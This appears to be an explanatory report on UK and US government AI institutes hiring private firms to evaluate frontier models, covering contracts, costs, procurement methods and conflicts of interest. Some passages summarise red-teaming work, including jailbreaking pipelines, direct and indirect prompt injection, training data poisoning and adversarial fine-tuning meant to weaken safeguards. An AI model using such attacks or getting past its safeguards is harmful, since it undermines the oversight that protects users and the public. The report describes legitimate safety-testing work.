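# Private contractors that test frontier AI models for government AI institutes

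## Why government AI institutes hire outside evaluators

Several governments run institutes that test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are known as developers. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The institutes' own staff do some of this testing, and private firms and nonprofits do some as contractors.

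The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has been building its testing team since November 2023, according to its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025.

The US institute grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards, and was first called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By then, President Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence"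 in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

The European AI Office also arranges tests of advanced models. It is a regulator with legal powers over developers, whereas the British and American institutes rely on developers' cooperation.

### How the institutes get the models

If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download and test it without permission. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US institute finished assessing it on 8 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

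Testing a model before its release is harder, because only the developer has it. The US institute gets access through voluntary agreements, the first two of which it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company, under which the institute would receive access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

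Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The two older agreements remain in force under updated memoranda, a spokesperson told the news site Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

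Developers frequently give the US institute versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, testers learn something about its safeguards but almost nothing about whether it could give the explanation, which a user who later gets around the refusal would receive. For the same reason, UK AISI wants a "helpful only" version of each model alongside the public version, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and access to fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow task).

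The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US institute leads the unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on the rest. Private contractors would need staff with security clearances to join the classified work, which rules out many of them.

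### From designing a test to reporting a score

An evaluation starts with a description of how harm could happen, which the UK institute calls a risk model. For example, an AI system might help someone attack critical infrastructure. The designers choose an ability that such an attack could involve and that they can test safely, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack (an exploit). They set up a practice computer system with that flaw, then give the model "scaffolding" (tools, prompts and a way to recover from errors) so that it can work through many steps by itself.

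The UK institute often uses a format called Capture the Flag, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in the target system. Software can mark the result because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. The designers also need to know how human experts, novices or other models perform on the same tasks, because a success rate means little without a baseline.

The two institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026. One of the benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) they used was ExploitBench, which starts from a vulnerability and measures whether a model can develop an exploit from end to end. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives each model's success rate on it with a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the results. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack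 ability, study shows* that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, while the top US models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%.

That large gap is in how the models performed on a set of tasks. It does not measure how often a criminal using Kimi K3 would get into a defended company network. The UK institute warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, because such tests do not mirror how people use these systems.

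Institutes can also report a result by comparing models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall capabilities about level with those of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was roughly six months behind. The chart behind this comparison uses a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has even odds of solving a task, a model 400 points higher should have odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance.

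Chemistry and biology tests have no equivalent of the flag in a capture-the-flag exercise, so experts write open-ended questions and a rubric listing what a fully or partly correct answer must contain. A second language model then grades the answers against the rubric, and the institute calibrates this grader using scores from human experts. Most of the difficulty is in writing questions that have a clear right answer and rubrics precise enough for a machine to apply.

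### Four jobs for a contractor

Writing test questions requires less access to the model than any other evaluation job. A virologist can write a question, a reference answer and a rubric without using an unreleased model. The questions are still sensitive because they may describe ways to cause harm, and because a test loses its value if the answers end up in a model's training data.

Building testing software doesn't require early access either. This software includes the programs that send tasks to a model and record what it does, as well as the practice systems for cyber tests. The UK institute released its own testing program, Inspect, as open source, so contractors can build on it and test their work on public models. Some prompts and settings need tuning once the new model arrives, but institute staff can do that.

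A human uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it, for instance by comparing volunteers who have the model with volunteers who have only internet search. The tasks must be harmless but still reveal something about misuse. These studies are hard enough to design that the US institute opened a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to public comment in November 2026. A contractor can run a study on a released model to find out what level of ability should cause concern, and the institute can then use cheaper automated tests to check newer models against that level. But if the study is meant to inform a decision about a particular release, the volunteers need the unreleased model.

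Testing the model itself before release always requires access to it. Much of this testing is red teaming, in which specialists try to draw out a model's harmful abilities or get past its safeguards. They may work through the set steps of a scenario, or start from a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. The UK institute keeps lists naming who may see what, and uses code names for each main company and each pre-deployment exercise. Each contractor on such a list adds to the people the developer has to trust.

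A contract with an institute is very weak evidence that a firm has seen an unreleased model, because a firm could supply thousands of biology questions without ever having access to one.

Contractors are easy to confuse with developer-commissioned evaluators, which are outside testers that a developer chooses to examine its own model, whether or not the developer pays them. The work can look identical, and one firm can do both kinds in the same year. The difference is that the institute picks the contractor, sets the scope and receives the findings, although the developer may still control access to the model.

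Grant-funded researchers also receive public money, but they usually propose their own questions and publish the results, while a contractor delivers a test that the institute has specified. Payment does not reliably distinguish the groups, since some agreements between institutes and outside bodies involve none. The US institute's mandate includes voluntary agreements with private "evaluators" as well as developers. Its outside partners include the company Scale AI and the nonprofit OpenMined, whose research agreement NIST lists among its updates.

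### The case for going outside

The most obvious reason to hire outsiders is that few people can do the work. A chemistry evaluation, for example, needs someone who knows enough chemistry to write the grading rubric and to recognise when a model's confident answer would fail in a laboratory. An institute might need that person for only six weeks, so a short contract suits it better than a permanent post, especially when the list of risks keeps changing.

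The testing window is also short, and the developer may be about to release the model. The UK institute's pilot system has three tiers of tests. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these find something worrying, standard tests with some manual work take another one to two weeks. The deepest tier, with full red teaming and possibly a human study, can take several weeks. To save time, the institute designs, reviews and approves its experiments, including the form of the final report, before it receives the model.

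Contractors can do much of that preparation in parallel, with one firm writing biology questions while another builds practice networks. They are less help once the testing period has begun, because an institute probably could not find red teamers, vet them and get the developer's consent within two weeks. Speed is therefore a good reason to hire contractors for questions and software, but it is a good reason to hire them to test the model itself only if the contract and vetting are already in place.

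UK AISI's published view of third-party evaluators supports some of this, but less than it might seem to, because UK AISI counts anyone other than the developer as a third party, including itself. It argues that such evaluators can check companies' claims, help developers fix weaknesses, advance the science of testing and keep governments informed. It also thinks the science is too young for a test to certify that a model is safe.

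These arguments support using outside evaluators in general, not private firms in particular. The argument about science applies well to private firms, since the institute expects more groups working on the problem to produce better methods. The argument about checking claims applies only partly, because it depends on the evaluator's "independence and absence of conflicts of interest", which a firm that also sells services to developers may lack. State evaluators can also use national security information that most private firms can't access. Whoever does the work, the institute needs enough expertise of its own to tell a good test from a bad one.

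The last reason is money, especially in the United States. The US institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. That is too little to employ a full team for every risk the institute is supposed to cover. Contractors cost money too, so the small budget also makes unpaid agreements attractive.

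### The US institute in late 2026

The US institute has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the job after four days in spring 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the institute still had no permanent director.

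The institute has also cut back on publishing its results. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the administration had told the institute to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The institute still published its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and by November the Associated Press described the institute as having stopped publishing its research.

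That description is a little too broad. The institute released the draft guide to uplift studies two weeks after the story, and it has also published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. But it seems to have stopped publishing test results. NIST's updates up to early December show no model assessment later than July. A contractor's work for the institute may now go into a report that nobody outside government reads.

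The institute's place in government is shifting too. In October the administration was planning to move three senior institute officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that institute officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

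The White House has written a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of frontier models, and the US institute has a role in it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by the August deadline set in a June executive order. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, so the public has no official text showing whether private contractors do any of the testing.

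## Faculty and the UK's first testing contracts

Faculty is a London company, founded in 2014, that builds AI systems for businesses and public bodies and advises them on using AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic it built an early warning system for the National Health Service. It does not train its own frontier models. In September 2023 it became one of the first outside firms the British government hired to work on the safety of such models, about two months before the government launched the UK institute.

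### Two awards without competition

The first contract was worth £487,325 and ran from 5 September to 3 November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) bought the work on behalf of the taskforce that became the UK institute. Contracts Finder (2023), a government site that lists public contracts, marks it as a direct award, meaning that DSIT gave the work to one supplier without competition. The listing also links to a page about the AI Safety Summit, which the government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In a 2026 job advert, Faculty claims that its technical work "catalysed" the summit.

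The work is publicly described only as research services with a "link to a unique capability Faculty have". DSIT did not explain what that capability was.

DSIT relied on Regulation 32(2)(b)(ii) of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, according to *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), its notice on Find Tender, the government's main procurement site. This rule lets a public body deal with a single supplier when competition is absent for technical reasons. It applies only if no reasonable alternative exists and the buyer has not caused the lack of competition by defining the requirement too narrowly. DSIT's only explanation was that Faculty alone could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", which repeats the legal test without giving facts that would let an outsider judge whether Faculty met it. DSIT published the notice on 4 October, when the contract was half over.

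In January 2024 DSIT made a second direct award to Faculty with the same justification. This one was more than twice as large, at £1,054,475 for three months' work, and again there was only one tender, as Find a Tender (2024) records. Contracts Finder (2024) lists four subjects:

- multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text
- a "jailbreaking pipeline", probably software that tries many ways of getting a model past its safeguards
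- "bio data obfuscation", which DSIT did not explain and which may mean disguising dangerous biological information
- spear-phishing, in which an attacker writes a fraudulent message for one particular victim

One firm is less likely to have had a unique ability in all four of these subjects than in just one, since writing convincing scam emails and handling biological data have very little in common. DSIT may have had a good reason to keep the four subjects together, such as a shared piece of software, but it did not publish one.

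DSIT also described other firms as the only possible supplier. The day before it published Faculty's second award, it announced that only the American security company Trail of Bits could carry out a £255,600 evaluation of AI "guardrails", according to Find Tender's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024). Guardrails are safeguards, and jailbreaking is a way of defeating them, so the two jobs sound closely related. DSIT's claims about both firms could be true if the jobs needed different tools, but the notices don't contain enough detail to tell.

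The paperwork for the January award is also careless. Someone entered the price, 1054475, as the contract's title. The buyer is listed as the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy, which the government had broken up almost a year earlier. The two government sites give different award dates, and one of them classifies the research as "works", a category meant for construction. These errors make it harder to assume anyone examined the "technical reasons" closely, though they don't affect what Faculty did.

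### Is direct award a sensible way to choose an evaluator?

The best argument for skipping a full competition is that time was short. In September 2023 the taskforce had eight weeks until the summit, and a competition could have taken most of that time. Few firms had any experience of testing frontier models. A detailed public tender for, say, tests of biological knowledge might also have revealed which dangerous abilities the government was worried about and how it planned to look for them.

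However, DSIT claimed that Faculty was unique, not that the contract was urgent. Uniqueness is a stronger claim, and outsiders can't check it. The 2015 regulations have a separate exception for extreme urgency, but it covers only events that the buyer could not have foreseen, and the government itself had chosen the date of the summit.

In a direct award, nobody compares the supplier with anyone else. Both Faculty notices list price as the award criterion, but with only one tender there was no other price to compare. Rival firms and university groups had no chance to show that they could do the work, and DSIT could not weigh Faculty against a supplier with fewer ties to AI developers. A direct award can also help justify the next one, because a firm that has spent two months inside a new government team knows the people and the software, and so really is better placed than others for the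 next job.

These costs seem acceptable for a short first contract, but they are harder to justify for a second award of more than £1 million.

In October 2025, DSIT again awarded a contract without competition, paying the Paris organisation SaferAI £63,542.92 to review the institute's risk assessment methods. It cited an absence of competition for technical reasons, according to Find Tender's *Justification* (2025).

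### The safeguards survey

DSIT bought its next known contract with Faculty through a dynamic purchasing system, an electronic list of approved suppliers run by the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing agency. A buyer can hold a small competition among the listed suppliers or buy directly from one of them. Suppliers probably competed for this contract, because Contracts Finder (2024) gives a closing date of 16 September 2024 and the order form refers to a tender from Faculty. The notice doesn't give the number of bids.

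Faculty won £298,630 for work from 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025. DSIT published two notices on the same day with the same value and dates. They almost certainly describe one contract, because BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), a copy of one notice on a procurement tracking site, lists an attachment with the order form's reference number, con_6894.

The job was to map the "attack surfaces, attack vectors, and system safeguards" of selected closed-source AI systems, whose developers keep the weights private. An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can reach a system, such as the chat window or a file upload, and an attack vector is a method of getting in. The institute's safeguards team wanted this for its threat models, which describe how a criminal might get past a system's defences and what help the system could then give.

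Faculty could have done much of this using only published research and the public versions of the systems. The work cost roughly £65,000 a month, down from about £250,000 in 2023 and £350,000 in early 2024. Competition may have lowered the price, and a survey probably also needs fewer engineers than a jailbreaking pipeline.

DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), the order form, names two key subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group Ltd and Tulpa Limited. Any check on Faculty's independence would have to cover them too. DSIT entered "None" under "special terms", so the government's standard contract applied without changes.

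### The redacted order of December 2024

A second order form with the same title, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), is dated 20 December 2024. Officials removed the contract's purpose, price, start and end dates, and staff names from this version. For the purpose and price they cited section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects commercial interests. For the dates they cited section 40, which protects personal information and is a strange reason to withhold the start date of a government contract. They also used section 40 to remove Faculty's business address and company number, both of which appear in the form for the safeguards survey.

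The remaining text sets the order's length at three months, with an option for three more. Faculty had to report and meet with officials every week, and DSIT paid monthly according to a rate card. Faculty agreed to cover computing costs up to a certain amount, and DSIT would reimburse any costs above that. This clause makes sense if Faculty expected to run or train AI models on a fairly large scale, though it doesn't show which models.

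The order also includes standard schedules on security, IT services and service levels that the safeguards order lacks. Unlike the safeguards order, it has no schedule for a supplier's tender. DSIT may therefore have bought directly from Faculty this time, though the missing schedule is only weak evidence of that.

On 19 December 2024, one day before the date on Faculty's order, DSIT awarded a contract for a "Strategic Business Partner" to help the institute develop the market for evaluations, partly by bringing in more organisations to build them. The search for this partner could explain Faculty's order, but Contracts Finder (2025) lists the consultancy Capgemini as the only winner, at £1,875,000.

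Faculty's order was probably a separate piece of technical work, because consulting on a market wouldn't normally need a clause on large computing bills or a negotiated right to reuse what the contractor builds. A parallel award is still possible, because the notice allowed for spending of up to £4.5 million and DSIT has hidden the purpose of Faculty's order.

### Who owns the work

The December order's one special term concerns intellectual property. The institute owns whatever Faculty develops under the contract, but Faculty gets a perpetual licence to use it. Faculty must tell the institute before reusing anything, and the institute can refuse if it has a reasonable justification.

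This is more generous to Faculty than the government's usual terms. Under the Crown Commercial Service's *Core Terms* (2021), the buyer owns new intellectual property and the supplier may use it only to carry out the contract, and only while the contract lasts. (That is version 1.0.3 of the terms. Faculty's orders use version 1.0.2, so the wording may differ slightly.)

Suppose Faculty built a program that searches for jailbreaks. Under the usual terms, Faculty would have to stop using it when the contract ended, but the December order would let Faculty ask to use it in paid work for OpenAI. The public might benefit, because OpenAI could fix weaknesses sooner. But OpenAI might learn how the institute tests its models and train a model to do well on those tests without making it safer in general. The institute could guard against this by refusing the request, provided that Faculty gives notice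 and someone at the institute understands the risk.

### Access, secrecy and conflicts of interest

Neither order form contains a term about access to AI models or special rules on who may publish the results. Both leave the deliverables to a separate specification, so the forms don't show whether Faculty tested a model before its release.

The standard terms cover confidentiality and conflicts of interest in general clauses that apply to suppliers of all kinds of AI services to government. The buyer can end the contract immediately if the supplier breaches the clauses on either subject. DSIT added nothing to the visible parts of either form about a supplier that also works for the companies whose models the institute tests.

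The standard terms do let DSIT audit Faculty's records, reject individual staff and end the contract if Faculty damages public trust in the department. DSIT can also end an order without giving a reason, but only with 90 days' notice, which makes this right almost useless in a three-month contract.

### Drones and OpenAI

In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Faculty was developing AI for military drones and reselling OpenAI's models while it worked for the institute. Faculty's partner on drones was the British start-up Hadean. According to the Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI*, Hadean had announced that the two companies were working on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and exploring autonomous swarms. The Morning Star also put Faculty's government contracts at £26.6 million or more. The institute's three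 awards with published prices total about £1.84 million, so the institute was a fairly small customer.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, told the Guardian that companies helping the institute needed to avoid organisational conflicts of interest. These arise when a contractor's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage. He thought Faculty had to explain how it kept its advice to the institute independent and avoided exploiting what it learned there in the rest of its business.

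Faculty replied that it had rigorous ethical policies and followed the Ministry of Defence's guidelines on AI. It also said that governments and developers trusted it because of its long experience in AI safety. DSIT declined to comment.

Faculty's reply addresses whether its defence work is ethical but not Sanchez-Graells's main point, because a company can follow every military guideline and still have a reason to go easy on a customer. For the institute's purposes, Faculty's sale of OpenAI's models is more worrying than its drone work. A damaging finding about those models could hurt Faculty's own sales, whereas selling drone software gives it no obvious reason to misreport how well a chatbot resists jailbreaking.

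Faculty works for AI developers as well as for government. OpenAI pays it to test its models, and on Faculty's *AI Safety & Governance* page, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praises the firm for helping to check that OpenAI's models meet the company's own safety standards. The 2026 job advert also lists Anthropic as a client.

This experience helps make Faculty useful, since a firm that has tested OpenAI's models for OpenAI knows a lot about how they fail. It also creates a problem for work like the safeguards survey, because if Faculty had learned of a weakness while working for a developer, its duty of confidentiality might have stopped it from telling the institute.

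The December order gives some support to Sanchez-Graells's concern about exploiting knowledge gained at the institute, because it expressly allows Faculty to reuse its work, though it also gives the institute a way to prevent abuse. Neither the order forms nor Faculty's reply offers much reassurance about Sanchez-Graells's other concern, independence. But the Guardian did not report that Faculty had softened or distorted any finding, so the objection is about incentives and missing safeguards rather than known misconduct.

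Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce and then the institute from June 2023, had been an investor in Faculty. He sold his stake even though Faculty was considered outside the scope of the taskforce's work, according to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. The sale price was based on the stake's value in June 2023, so he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment.

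DSIT did not publish the date of the sale, so Hogarth may still have held the shares when Faculty got its first contract that September. If he did, his agreement with the department required him to stay out of the decision. These protections are much more specific than anything in Faculty's order forms.

### Faculty under Accenture

The consulting company Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty on 16 March 2026. Accenture (2026) did not disclose the price, which BusinessCloud put at more than $1 billion. More than 400 Faculty employees joined Accenture, a company of about 784,000 people. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, kept that job and became Accenture's chief technology officer.

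Under the standard terms, DSIT can end a contract if the supplier changes ownership without DSIT's written approval. That right probably didn't matter for the December 2024 order, which would have expired by about mid-2025 even with its extension, but it would matter for any later contract that DSIT has not published. The sale also makes conflicts of interest harder to trace, because the interests to check now include those of a global consultancy that helps companies adopt AI.

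It is unclear whether Faculty still works for the institute. Its 2026 job advert uses the present tense to describe work with the UK government on AI safety, but mentions the institute only as something Faculty helped to set up. The December 2024 order is the latest known contract between them. Faculty still has government work. Contracts Finder (2025) lists a contract, running until August 2027, to help a government department build central AI infrastructure.

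## The UK institute's wider supplier market

Faculty was neither the first nor the largest of the UK institute's outside suppliers. In July 2023, six weeks before Faculty started, the taskforce that became the institute hired Trail of Bits to build tests of models' hacking abilities. The four-week contract cost £164,700 (DSIT, 2023). In September Trail of Bits got a second cyber contract, for £406,100. According to Find a Tender, DSIT justified it by citing a "unique capability", the same phrase it used for Faculty.

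Between 15 January and 15 February 2024, DSIT announced direct awards to five suppliers and described each as the only one that could do the work. They were Faculty, Trail of Bits, the security start-up Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), the American nonprofit research group Rethink Priorities, and the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse. FutureHouse was hired for £235,084 to write biology tests in which the model can use tools. Find a Tender gives no further detail about this work.

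DSIT's claims about cyber testing are hard to reconcile. In September 2023, it claimed that Trail of Bits had a unique capability for this work, but by February 2024 it claimed that only Pattern Labs could supply the "cyber evaluation" in DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024). By May, DSIT was apparently taking bids for cyber tests. The jobs may have differed in ways that the notices don't describe.

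From mid-2024, DSIT bought most of the institute's outside work through approved-supplier lists like the one it used for Faculty's safeguards survey. The institute wanted to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", according to a contract notice copied on the procurement site Intelapp, *AI Strategic Business Partner*. The table lists the main contracts since January 2024, except Faculty's. DSIT may not have held a competition for approved-list purchases where the table gives no number of bids.

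| Supplier | Task | Value | Dates | Method of award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Evaluation of safeguards | £255,600 | From January 2024 | Direct award |
| FutureHouse | Biology tests with tools | £235,084 | From January 2024 | Direct award |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber tests, safeguards, advice | £293,151 | February to April 2024 | Direct award |
| Rethink Priorities | Sets of test tasks | £155,012 | From February 2024 | Direct award |
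| Gray Swan | Cyber tests and agent safeguards | £440,000 | June to October 2024 | Approved list |
| Deloitte | Automated chemistry and biology tests | £400,000 | From July 2024 | Approved list, 4 bids |
| Imperial College Projects | Human uplift trial in a biology laboratory | £210,281 | From August 2024 | Approved list, 2 bids |
| Pattern Labs | Attacks on AI systems, and defences | £459,875 | September 2024 to June 2025 | Approved list |
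| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluations | £459,000 | September 2024 to June 2025 | Approved list |
| Smarter Society | Administering the evaluation fund | £2,300,000 | October 2024 to March 2025 | Approved list |
| Rethink Priorities | Capture-the-flag cyber tests | £545,000 | December 2024 to September 2025 | Approved list |
| Capgemini | Developing the market for evaluations | £1,875,000 | December 2024 to March 2025 | Approved list |
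| RAND Europe | Human uplift studies in cyber | £692,955 | January to October 2025 | Approved list |
| Deloitte | Chemistry and biology evaluations | £950,000 | From February 2025 | Open tender, 3 bids |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy research and evaluations | £5,000,000 | From July 2025 | Approved list, 18 bids |
| Prolific | Recruiting study participants | £5,000,000 | From August 2025 | Approved list, 2 bids |
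| SaferAI | Review of risk assessment methods | £63,543 | From October 2025 | Direct award |
| RAND Europe | AI risks in critical infrastructure | £348,959 | January to July 2026 | Approved list |

These contracts total about £19.7 million, and the two £5 million contracts from summer 2025 make up just over half of that. The direct awards total only about £1 million. Official forms make direct awards look more common than they were, because DSIT files many approved-list purchases as awards "without prior publication of a call for competition", the label it also uses for direct awards. The £5 million contract for cyber and autonomy research has that label even though 18 suppliers bid for it.

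Competitive bidding was often slow. Gray Swan started work about seven weeks after bidding for its contract closed, and RAND Europe started its cyber studies five months after. At that pace, a competition in September 2023 could easily have delayed work until after the Bletchley summit, which supports DSIT's decision not to hold one. But DSIT could also move quickly. Smarter Society started work only 12 days after bidding closed.

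### Pattern Labs and the cyber tests

Pattern Labs' first contract began on 1 February 2024, for £195,434. In April, DSIT raised the price by half and extended the work to 25 April (DSIT, 2024).

On 17 September 2024 Pattern Labs received two more contracts, with the same dates and almost the same price. They are almost certainly separate contracts rather than duplicates, because they had different closing dates for bids and describe different jobs. All three contracts together come to about £1.2 million.

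One of the September contracts was for new attacks on AI systems and ways to stop them. DSIT (2024) lists the possible deliverables as reports, working code, and sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Pattern Labs had to supply a research team that met with an institute researcher every week. The attacks had to resemble ones likely to occur in the real world, according to the news site PublicTechnology, which reported on the text of the contract. It named four likely methods:

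- direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types instructions meant to override the system's rules
- indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides the instructions in something the system will read, such as a web page
- training data poisoning, in which the attacker plants harmful material in the data used to train the model
- adversarial fine-tuning, in which the attacker gives a finished model extra training to weaken its safeguards

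The institute wanted to know how a criminal could get a model's help with chemical weapons, fraud or election interference, for example. The contract excluded attacks that steal users' data or interrupt a service. The target systems included the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2. All were already public, so Pattern Labs could have done much of the work without pre-deployment access.

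The other September contract gave Pattern Labs more influence over the institute's testing. DSIT (2024) asked it to plan a full set of cyber evaluations, explain why the set was comprehensive, and design the tests. The plan had to cover AI abilities that would signal a substantial rise in the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people can do without AI. Pattern Labs also had to give feedback on other evaluations DSIT produced. A firm that plans the whole set, rather than just writing questions to order, can leave out a danger altogether as well as write bad questions. The institute would need its own cyber experts to notice the omission.

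The institute also got cyber tests from suppliers other than Pattern Labs. DSIT (2024) records a four-month contract with "Grey Swan Security", almost certainly the American start-up Gray Swan. The company had to build private capture-the-flag exercises for particular skills, build a longer exercise that simulates an attack from start to finish, and measure how easily an attacker could get past the safeguards of AI agents (models connected to outside tools). Rethink Priorities later built capture-the-flag tests too. Some overlap between suppliers is useful, because one firm's idea of a realistic attack may be wrong, and if one set of tests leaks, the institute still has the others.

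### How the evaluation fund worked

In October 2024 the institute tried a different approach, buying tests from many outside builders through an intermediary. DSIT hired Smarter Society, a small London company, to administer a fund for this, aiming to "massively increase" the number of evaluations the institute had, according to DSIT (2025). DSIT allowed for up to £5.3 million in spending and awarded the contract at £2.3 million. The procurement site Stotles gives the contract's title as *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*.

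The fund probably paid for a bounty programme that the institute ran at the same time. AISI's announcement, *Opening our dangerous capabilities evaluation and agent scaffoldings bounty*, doesn't mention Smarter Society. But the bounty had the same purpose, and its last deadline for finished work, 15 March 2025, was about two weeks before Smarter Society's contract ended.

Individuals and organisations could propose tests. The institute wanted evaluations of whether a model can do risky things on its own, such as copying itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license scaffolding.

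Applicants first submitted a design. The institute extended the deadline from 30 November to 14 December because so many people were interested. A member of its technical staff reviewed each design, and applicants whose evaluation designs were accepted got £2,000 for computing costs. They then built the evaluation with feedback from the institute. The institute provided a code template for evaluations and asked for scaffolding that would run in Inspect, its testing program.

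The institute paid the full bounty only for finished work that met its criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, with more for exceptional work. A developer whose task did not meet the criteria could therefore work for weeks and receive only the money for computing.

If the fund did pay for the bounty, the institute's staff chose the tests and Smarter Society probably handled contracts and payments. DSIT has not published how much of the £2.3 million was Smarter Society's fee, but the total is large for five months of administration, so most of it was probably meant for the people building tests. At the usual rates, including the computing money, the full sum would have paid successful builders for roughly 135 to 460 tasks. The real number was probably lower, because the fund also had to cover Smarter Society's fee and may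 have paid for work on refusals and jailbreaks.

A bounty can reach people who would never join a government supplier list, such as a security researcher with one good idea and a month to work on it. But more people outside the institute also learn what is in the tests. DSIT's notice names only Smarter Society, so it doesn't show who built the tests or whether any of those people worked for AI developers.

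### Who does Rethink Priorities' work?

Rethink Priorities has won about £5.7 million in contracts for the institute, roughly three times the published value of Faculty's contracts. The first, a direct award in February 2024, was for creating suites of evaluation tasks (DSIT, *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)*, 2024). The second was for capture-the-flag tests of the separate abilities a model would need to carry out a cyberattack (DSIT, 2025).

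The £5 million contract went to Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of Rethink Priorities, on 1 July 2025. Of the 18 bidders, 13 were small or medium-sized businesses. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value (wider benefits to society) for 10%, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). The contract is worth twice DSIT's first estimate of £2.5 million, and DSIT gave no reason for the increase.

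Rethink Priorities is the named supplier because it is the legal body that holds the contracts, but a team it sponsors could do the testing instead of its own staff. As a "fiscal sponsor", it lends other groups its legal status and handles their administration, such as hiring and payments, for a fee. According to Rethink Priorities' *Seeking new impactful projects to support*, it sponsored or incubated seven projects in 2024, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Epoch, which studies trends in AI.

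Apollo Research is a plausible candidate for the first contract because its main business is writing evaluations, but this is a guess, as none of the three notices names a team. The case for Apollo is weaker for the £5 million contract, because Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* page describes both Apollo and Epoch as previously sponsored projects. Rethink Priorities could also have hired its own specialists or used subcontractors.

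The missing name matters because a sponsored team could have conflicts of interest that a check on Rethink Priorities alone would miss. If such a team does the work, the institute needs to know who else pays it. The public doesn't know who the testers are, though the institute presumably does.

### Chemistry, biology and human uplift

Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, has two of the chemistry and biology contracts. The first, DSIT's *LLM Bio Benchmarking* (2024), was for automated tests covering the full range of relevant abilities in both sciences. DSIT awarded the second through an open tender, in which any firm could bid without first joining an approved list. The tender attracted three bids, fewer than the first contract did, and took six months from the tender notice to the award.

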